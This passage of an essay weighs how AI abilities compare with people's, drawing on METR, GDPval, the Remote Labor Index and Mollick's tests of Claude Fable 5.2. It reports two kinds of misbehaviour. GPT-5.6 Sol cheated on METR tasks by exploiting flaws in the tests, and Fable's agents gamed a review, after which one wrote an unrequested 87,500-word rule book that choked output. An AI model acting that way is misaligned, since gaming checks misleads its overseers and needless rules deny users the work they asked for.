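Astra is a partial test because it has attempted both kinds of work, and none of the papers it wrote for Lee and colleagues met all of their requirements. This fits Williams's suggestion better than the idea that mathematical skill brings every other research skill with it. Yudkowsky could answer that there is not yet a definite test for whether a paper is sound, and that developers are working on one. Even on his view, a model's mathematical results are good evidence about its ability at other checkable work and much weaker evidence about the rest.

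### Is the combination already superintelligence?

Smith thinks the word "superintelligence" already applies. He grants that AI is only about as good as people at language, recognising patterns and handling concepts, and worse at some other things, but says it combines these abilities with the speed and memory that computers have had for decades. An AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, know every field at once and work without rest, which no human can do. He thinks AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant, but that this hardly matters, just as chimpanzees' better working memory doesn't mean that people lack general intelligence.

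His best example is the more than a thousand open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao observed that people would never go through them all to find the dozen easiest, but AI systems do. According to figures Smith quotes, AI tools had helped get about 100 of these problems marked as solved within months. The tools mostly helped by searching the literature thoroughly for existing answers, but in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input.

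Smith wrote this before the results of autumn 2026, which support his claim that average judgment combined with an enormous capacity for work can produce new science. The results don't settle whether "superintelligence" is the right name for that combination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word for an intellect that far exceeds people in practically every field, and Smith accepts that AI does not do this. When Elon Musk declared after the Riemann proof that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that fully self-driving cars had not arrived, according to El Cronista (2026).

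A more serious objection is that people have had computers since the 1940s, so an AI system should be compared with a person who has a search engine and a powerful computer. That combination already had superhuman memory and speed, and nobody called it superintelligent. Smith can answer that the person was the slow part, and that a model that reads and reasons at computer speed removes the delay. This is true when a computer can also check the result, as in the search through Erdős's problems, but faster reading saves little time when the delay comes from deciding whether a result is worth anything, as in the shadow evaluations.

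## Comparing the abilities of AI and people

Smith calls AI superintelligent because of what it does well, and LeCun answered Musk by naming something it does badly. Settling such arguments requires a way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. A *capability profile* gives a system's level on each of many abilities, compared with a human reference. A profile is *jagged* if the system is far above the human level on some tasks and far below it on others.

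The description of AI abilities as "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, and several colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 management consultants, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks, such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the work, finished about 25% faster and produced better results. On another business problem, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those who had it.

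According to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), Mollick coined the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between what AI can and can't do. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. In an experiment with GPT-4, consultants couldn't tell which tasks were beyond the model, so some of them trusted wrong answers. GPT-4's limits no longer describe current AI, and the experiment measured people working with AI. Measuring AI itself against people requires a list of abilities or tasks, with a human standard for each.

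### Ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Marcus is a co-author, so this is probably the earlier definition that Forrester used against him.

The ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of intelligence testing. Psychologists gave many tests to the same people, looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well, and treated each group as a sign of one underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability out of 10, for a total out of 100.

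| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
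| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or move a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's score is the sum of points for narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (finding a hidden rule), two for deduction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the adaptation point, which depends on tests such as sorting cards by an unstated rule when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong".

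A system can earn at most 10 points for each ability, so the scoring ignores superhuman performance. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that language models know far more than any person, but GPT-5 gets only 9 points for general knowledge because it missed part of what an educated adult knows about culture. GPT-5's total score of 57% doesn't mean that it can do 57% of what people do. Few people would score 100%, since Hendrycks and colleagues say a perfect score represents someone highly proficient in every skill tested.

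GPT-5 lost the most points on long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it starts each session without anything it learned in the last one unless software provides notes. GPT-5's visual scores were also well below the human level. Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from GPT-4o's 43.8%, on part of a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%. In another test, where models judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than guessing.

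The definition's website, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The latest scores therefore describe the AI of August 2025, before the gains on ARC-AGI-3 and in research mathematics, so GPT-5's 57% is not a reliable measure of how far AI is from human level in late 2026.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine. The ten abilities are groups of tests that tend to go together *in people*, and the tests might group differently in a language model, which developed in a very different way. For example, a person who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good memory for other things too. A computer can store the digits perfectly, but that doesn't show how well it remembers a conversation.

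Khoja and Hiscott, who defend the definition, give the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the test taker picks the shape that completes a pattern in a grid. AI models did worse than most people when they saw the images. When they received the same problems as text descriptions, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Enlarging the coloured grids in an early ARC puzzle also made models do much worse, although the logic was the same and a person would hardly notice the change. The 2025 models' scores on these tests apparently depended largely on how well they could see the images, whereas the scores of people with good eyesight mainly reflect how well they reason.

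Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many AI abilities improve together as the amount of computing used in training increases. If so, scores on two tests may be correlated simply because bigger models do better on both, even if the tests have nothing else in common.

Companies may also train models on the test questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues define tasks in general terms, which lets evaluators rephrase questions or use new ones. This helps to show whether a model can really do the task, but not whether the task indicates the same underlying ability as in people. That objection is most serious for the total score, which assumes that the ten abilities are the right parts to add up. Individual results are easier to defend, because a model that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a practical limitation however psychologists would classify it.

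Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* makes a different objection, that intelligence tests contain only problems with clear answers. How to live a good life is a vague problem, and someone who tries to solve it may never learn whether they succeeded. The essay argues that AI has plenty of the intelligence needed for clear problems but lacks the kind needed for vague ones, which nobody can train or check. That overstates the difficulty, because teachers and editors regularly train people's judgment without an answer key. But none of the ten abilities covers taste, or knowing which problem is worth working on, so a machine could in principle score 100 and still choose its research projects badly.

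### Averages and minimums

Suppose one machine scores 50% on each of ten abilities, while another scores 100% on five of them and 0% on the other five. Both average 50%, but the first machine's lowest score is 50% and the second's is 0%.

The two machines differ greatly in a way the average does not show. Suppose a task needs one or more of the ten abilities, chosen at random, and a machine can do the task only if it is at the full human level on each one. The second machine could do half of the tasks that need one ability, 22% of those that need two (5/10 × 4/9) and 8% of those that need three. The first machine could do none of them, although none of its abilities is especially weak. It might still manage easier versions of all the tasks, which the second machine could not.

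People who call a machine "human-level" usually mean that it could take a person's place in a wide range of situations. Its lowest ability score is a better test of this claim than its average, because strength in mathematics doesn't make up for forgetting what the client asked for. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90% on their own measure with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

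The average does put a limit on how bad the minimum can be. If ten scores average *A*%, the lowest possible score for any one ability is found by assuming that the other nine are perfect:

minimum ≥ 10*A* − 900

A model can average 90% while scoring zero on one ability, but to average 95% it must score at least 50% on every ability. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, which is therefore partly a forecast about how well the model will do on its weakest ability.

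Using the minimum also has problems. The result depends on how finely the list divides abilities, because the lowest score on a list of a hundred skills will usually be lower than on a list of ten. The minimum can also be too strict for people. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. They are correlated, so the share is higher, but many capable adults would still fail. A fairer rule would combine a typical human average with a lower floor for each ability, set at a level that nearly all adults reach. This would exclude a machine that forgets everything overnight without excluding people who are very bad at mental arithmetic.

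A system can compensate for a weak ability when something else can do the same job. In such cases, Khoja and Hiscott's suggestion that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link" is too pessimistic. A model can look up a fact it doesn't remember, or keep notes in its *context window*, the text it can read at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they break down when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. People use notebooks and reference books too, so a workaround that works shouldn't disqualify a machine. Whether a workaround works has to be tested. thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays a report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had trouble with memory in Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a vending-machine business.

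Greg Brockman of OpenAI has also described AGI in terms of a minimum level of ability. Before Astra's release, he put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to remain jagged, but with a floor high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This claim is clearer than the percentage because a single task well below the floor would count against it.

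Average scores are still useful for ranking models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 led it with 173.4, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 169.8. But Fable 5.2 was also among the six models that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee when Hong tested them, so leading the index doesn't mean that a model meets that standard.

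### Time horizons

METR compares AI with people by length of task. It has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks more often than long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of success, and *β* measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% *time horizon*.

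A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may finish in one hour itself. If *β* is 1, the same model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 90% of tasks that take about an hour and 47 minutes. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person less than 10 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work should therefore use a different horizon from a forecaster who wants to know what AI can sometimes do.

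METR's human times come from skilled testers who are new to the task. Someone who has worked on a program for years may fix a bug in it much faster. A horizon of 16 hours therefore corresponds to roughly two days' work for a capable newcomer, and possibly much less for the person who usually does the job.

The method gave clear results while models failed many of the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading models' horizon had been doubling every four months. But in 2026, METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours, because the task set had too few longer tasks to measure beyond that.

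In this range, a few extra successes or a slightly different curve can more than double the estimated 50% horizon, without any direct evidence about longer tasks. Suppose that a model succeeds at 80% of 8-hour tasks and the set contains nothing longer. The formula gives a 50% horizon of 32 hours with *β* = 1, and 128 hours with *β* = 0.5, a more gradual decline. If the model succeeds at 90% of the 8-hour tasks, the horizon with *β* = 1 rises to 72 hours.

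Cheating caused an even larger uncertainty for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model cheats when it passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. METR's estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At one doubling every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. The low figure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed, while the high figure includes tasks it passed without doing the work. METR would have to repair the tasks and run them again to find out what Sol can do honestly.

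*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

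Software can mark sixteen hours of programming, but it can't mark sixteen hours spent choosing a research question, even though the tasks are equally long. A time horizon is an average over the kinds of work METR included, so a model can have a long horizon on one kind and a short one on another.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because a computer has to be able to mark them. OpenAI's October figures fit his argument. Its agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon below four hours on such work. Naam also says that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

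The two sets of tasks differ in more than length, so the comparison doesn't prove METR's measurements wrong. An OpenAI employee may leave out context that a colleague would know, while METR's instructions have to be complete enough for an outsider. The comparison does show that people shouldn't assume that a time horizon measured on METR's tasks applies to ordinary research. Naam's own figures come from a few months at a small number of companies, so they are a weak basis for inferring a long-term trend.

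### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Comparing AI with people at paid work avoids some of these problems, because employers have already decided that the tasks are worth doing. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet for an auditor. Each task comes with instructions and any necessary files, and professionals took about seven hours per task on average.

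Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Mollick reported in *The Shape of the Thing* (March 2026) that the latest models had reached 82%.

To interpret that figure, one needs to know how often experts declare a tie. If the share of ties is *r*, an AI that is exactly as good as the professionals will win half of the remaining comparisons and score

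*r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2

The score counts both wins and ties, so a model equal to the professionals would score 50% if there were no ties and 67% if a third of comparisons were ties. It would score 82% only if 64% were ties. The best models of early 2026 were therefore probably better than the professionals at these tasks on average. The score doesn't measure how bad the losing 18% were. An expert records the same loss for a slightly dull report as for one with a serious error, although the difference would matter a lot to a client.

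The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. They include animations, architectural drawings, computer games, product designs and audio editing. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11 hours, and the average was about 29. The AI system receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's work. The score is the share of projects that pass.

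When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 passed under 2%, although it had won or tied about 40% of its comparisons on GDPval. The two tests give such different impressions of the same model for several reasons:

- GDPval mostly asks for documents, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects require somebody to look at a 3D model or listen to a recording, and GPT-5's visual and auditory scores in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues were only 4 and 6 out of 10.
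- The freelance projects are longer and have more parts, so failures add up as they do over Lao Mein's nine steps. If each part independently has an 82% chance of being acceptable, a project with 10 parts succeeds 14% of the time and one with 20 parts succeeds 2% of the time.
- An expert on GDPval can prefer a report with a flaw if the professional's version is duller. A freelance client can't use a file that won't open or a video that ends halfway through.

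Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval gives the AI complete instructions at the start, while many employees have to find out what their manager wants. The index leaves out work that requires discussion with the client, and freelancers advertise some kinds of work far more than others. A high score on GDPval is good evidence that AI can produce many of the documents people are paid to write. The index is the better test of whether a client could hand over a project and receive finished work.

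The newest models rank differently on different benchmarks. Fable 5.2 made a gain on the Remote Labor Index that thezvi calls large and important, and he concludes that it can handle tasks that were previously impossible. But Anthropic's cheaper model Opus 5.5 stayed slightly ahead of it on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. thezvi points out that GDPval-AA relies on a judge's opinion of the finished work, but the Remote Labor Index relies on judges too, so this can't fully explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Fable's advantage appears mainly on long and complex projects, for which thezvi recommends it. GDPval-AA also compares AI systems with one another, so Opus's lead doesn't show how either model compares with people.

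### Where Claude Fable 5.2 falls short

In April 2025 Mollick called the leading models "Jagged AGI", in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He considered them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know when to trust them. In November 2026 he used the same phrase for Fable 5.2 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, but wrote that the jaggedness no longer came from simple errors or invented facts, which made it harder to describe.

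Mollick's working definition of AGI is an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. He acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, because they also involve dealing with people and the physical world. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

Much of Fable's work impressed Mollick. From a single instruction, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console with six games, although he could find no public guide for this. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were about to fund. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch because he doubted that Fable could deliver what customers would pay for, so the test covers only the planning.

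Fable's main weakness was judgment. Mollick asked it for an engaging website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of material and tests. The second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without checking what Auden had written about them. It could fix each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

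Mollick saw a similar problem in a research paper for which Fable chose the question and found the data. The paper estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Other records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Nobody has fully checked these findings. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Fable had also not registered its plan publicly in advance, though he had asked it to, and had written parts of the plan after seeing earlier results.

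The clearest example comes from a larger project described in 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). Mollick had Fable direct teams of agents to build 3D virtual worlds, and they made 328 in two days. The quality was uneven, and three teams independently built a cyclone of animals. Mollick told them to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones.

The agents tested "polish" by requiring a new version of a world to beat the old one in 12 test pictures, judged by a panel of AI reviewers. Teams learned to fix only what those pictures showed, so the lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. By the next morning there was an 84-section rule book that nobody had requested. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and approving a world took about a day. Output had dropped from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Mollick then had Fable set up a separate team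 to review the whole process, and output rose to more than 30 a day.

Nearly every project had critics or fact-checkers, but they only found faults and added corrections. None asked whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no longer fun, so Mollick had to do that himself. Agents in the shadow evaluations did much the same, adding caveats to a weak study when they should have started a better one.

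Mollick may be partly to blame. He admits that "polish" was vague and that he often couldn't tell whether the agents or his management had caused a problem. He also remarks that if creating a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people wouldn't qualify. But an experienced human manager who saw output fall by more than 90% would probably have asked him what he wanted, so the agents' failure to ask is better evidence of poor judgment than their rule book.

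Mollick's account is one person's impression, and no human team did the same assignments for comparison. He tested the model before its release and chose the tasks himself. Topol describes him as independent of the AI companies. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026), who couldn't afford to repeat the tests, considers the account convincing if one trusts Mollick's honesty.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a more formal test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes its safety report on Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. Teams of specialists had 16 hours to complete difficult scientific assignments in biology and other fields using the model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. But the report also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as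 citing papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was. A specialist can correct such mistakes, but a less experienced user might accept them, as some of the consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answers in 2023.

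## Whether AI's pattern of abilities will come to match ours

Between 2023 and 2026, the typical failings of the leading models changed from wrong answers to poor judgment. Most people in the debate expect AI to keep improving, but they disagree about how its pattern of abilities will change. AI could keep strengths and weaknesses quite unlike a person's, or it could come to resemble us as developers fix the weaknesses. A third possibility is that AI will reach human level in its weakest areas only after far surpassing it in everything else.

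### Why the patterns may stay different

People and language models learn from different material. A child spends years looking, grasping and falling over before reading anything, while a model's training starts with more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. That training therefore gives models a lot of information about what people write down, and much less about what nobody needs to write down, such as how hard to grip an egg.

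Later training adds to the difference. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The method needs a reliable score. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, says this is why AI had advanced so fast in mathematics and programming. Her counterexample is planning a child's summer, which involves fitting together day camps, week-long camps, reviews and the plans of the child's friends. The job needs no great intellect, and parents manage it with a few summers' experience and vague feedback. But a model can't practise it millions of times, because nobody has a good way of scoring the result.

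Models also run on different hardware from brains. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor carries out billions of operations. Once a model has a skill, its owner can run thousands of copies, whereas every new surgeon has to learn surgery from scratch. Toner expects AI's effects to be uneven because people can multiply some of its abilities 100,000 times while still struggling to get others working once. But a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, which makes AI less useful where customers, hackers or enemy armies are trying to mislead it.

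Current models also don't keep learning on the job. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances and has to know how several clumsy web portals work, which guidance is out of date, and whom to phone for an exception. An employee picks this up over months, but somebody would have to write it all down for a model, and much of it would be useless at another university.

Of these differences, AI's superhuman strengths are more likely to last than its weaknesses. AI that runs on processors will always be fast and easy to copy, so some of its strengths will remain unlike ours. Its weaknesses depend more on what developers do. They can record more of the physical world, look for ways to score vague tasks, and try to build models that keep learning.

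### Moravec's paradox, driving and robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this pattern, now called *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

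Language models of the GPT-4 generation fitted the paradox well. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave six of them most of a standard adult intelligence test. On verbal comprehension, five scored at or above the 99th percentile of people. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five scored below the 1st percentile and the other scored at the 10th.

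But perception isn't always hard for machines. Programs matched trained people at recognising the contents of photographs years before any program could do research mathematics. The supply of data explains this better than evolution does, since developers could train those programs on more than a million labelled photographs.

Driving is a harder case for both explanations, and it came up in a well-known exchange after the Riemann proof. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* (2026) reports. According to El Cronista, he did not name the model or offer specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since there was still no level-5 autonomous driving. He wrote that most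 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

One of three objections NDTV (2026) quotes from other users is that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't close the gap. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours (17 × 365 × 16), which is one ten-thousandth of a billion. Moravec could add that evolution prepared the teenager's brain for much of the task, which would explain why the teenager learns efficiently but wouldn't help the machine do the same.

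Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers. The industry calls a car level 4 if it drives itself without supervision in certain areas or conditions, and level 5 if it can go wherever a competent person could drive. Waymo runs level-4 taxis in several American cities, and its own published comparisons show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have there. LeCun and his critic can both be right, because such a car may crash less often than people do within its territory but can't drive in as many places as a teenager can.

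Driving also requires unusual reliability. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a car that handles 99.9% of situations correctly would be dangerous. Dangerous situations are rare even in a huge set of recordings, which helps explain why billions of hours have not been enough.

The third critic compared LeCun's post to mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for failing to count the Rs in "strawberry". Many failures that people once laughed at have disappeared, which is a good reason not to treat any particular weakness as permanent. But driverless cars are a poor example of weaknesses disappearing quickly, since their developers have repeatedly missed their own predictions.

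None of the three objections contradicts LeCun's point about robots, where Moravec's paradox still looks strongest. Factory robots weld car bodies quickly and precisely in spaces that engineers have arranged around them, but an eight-year-old can tidy a room she has never seen and work out why a drawer won't open. Robots also have the least data to learn from, because no collection of recorded touch and grip is close in size to the text on the internet. The evolutionary and data-scarcity explanations both predict this weakness, so it can't show which one is right.

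LeCun draws a broader conclusion from such cases. In September he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable route to intelligence like ours, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He favours systems that build an internal model of the world and predict what will happen in it. He runs a company, AMI Labs, and so would benefit if the usual approach failed.

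A paper LeCun co-wrote, summarised in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, says that people should stop judging AI by how closely it imitates humans. It describes human intelligence as highly specialised. By its account, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and people seem general to themselves because they can't see their blind spots. On this view our profile of abilities is jagged too, and there is no special reason to expect a machine to reproduce it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to similar arguments, saying that brains are "extremely general". LeCun and his co-authors would judge a system by how fast it learns new skills. The comparison with 20 hours of driving practice does this, so his reply to Musk need not conflict with the paper.

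In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) attributes such disagreements to some people judging AI by its best performance and others by its worst. Neither standard shows whether the gap between best and worst is shrinking.

### Why AI may come to resemble us

Models learn mostly from what people have written, drawn and filmed, and companies sell them to do work that people now do. Both facts push AI towards the human pattern of abilities. When a model fails at something customers find easy, they complain, researchers turn the complaint into a benchmark, and developers train models to do better on it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people could solve but AI couldn't, stopped being a hard test for AI in less than six months.

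However, learning from human work can make a model resemble humanity's written output more than it resembles any one person. To predict text by chemists, lawyers and Portuguese poets, a model has to learn something from each of them, and no person knows all that. But the same text gives it very little practice in remembering last week's conversation.

The stronger argument for convergence is that developers know what is missing. In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as gaps, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By continual learning, he meant that a system should update its knowledge as it encounters new things, as people do. On memory, he said that assistants lose track of important details in long tasks, and on reasoning, that models able to solve hard mathematics could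 still make elementary mistakes.

Hassabis nevertheless moved his forecast for AGI closer. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and in 2026 he gave 2028 or 2029. He evidently expects engineers to fill the gaps on his list. He also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments pay attention, so his dates may not be purely predictions.

The list has held up reasonably well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far reasoning can go when a computer checks every step, but it doesn't show that AI has stopped making careless mistakes elsewhere. In the ten-ability comparison, GPT-5 scored zero only on long-term memory storage, and Fable 5.2 still had trouble with memory in a long simulation. These problems are familiar and commercially important, so they will attract a lot of effort, but we can't infer from that how soon the effort will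 succeed.

### Do different abilities rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain it. Researchers have found a similar pattern in AI by treating models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs of different types.

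A related method looks for a *common factor*, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the share of the variation it captures is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.9, a single factor accounts for 92.5% of the variance in scores. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for 25%. In human intelligence tests, the common factor usually accounts for 40–60%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks.

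Much of that comes from time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two abilities that both improved between 2023 and 2025 will correlate, even if they are unrelated. To account for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and studied how far each model was above or below the line. The common factor still accounted for 77%. Models that were good for their date at one thing therefore tended to be good for their date at the others, which supports the idea of a shared ability. But the sample is small, and the companies behind those models may have had more money and better data for everything.

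Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but an ability that developers neglected would improve only in the deep world.

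One piece of evidence slightly favours the contingent explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that, in a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, the common factor accounted for about half of the variation. Models scored high on a second, much weaker factor if they were good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were nearly all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefits apparently didn't spread to everything else. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because the second factor was barely distinguishable from chance.

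Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a more direct test in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She would look at how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulations, carries over to messier tasks such as booking flights. She said good benchmarks for this kind of transfer don't exist.

Even a perfect common factor would show only that AI's abilities rise together. For AI to approach the human pattern, its weak abilities must rise faster than its strong ones. Suppose three successive models score 40, 50 and 60 on a reasoning test, and 5, 6 and 7 on a visual test that any child can pass. The correlation is exactly 1, but the gap has grown from 35 points to 53.

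The same limit applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method gives each model *m* a single capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, then predicts the score from the difference:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* describes how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, acknowledges that no single number really captures a model's capabilities and adopts one mainly for simplicity. A task that is trivial for people but difficult for models gets a high *D*, and the index doesn't show how odd that is.

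*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that larger models can do worse than smaller ones on some benchmarks, and that giving a model more steps to reason can lower its accuracy.

### Toner's argument and the replies

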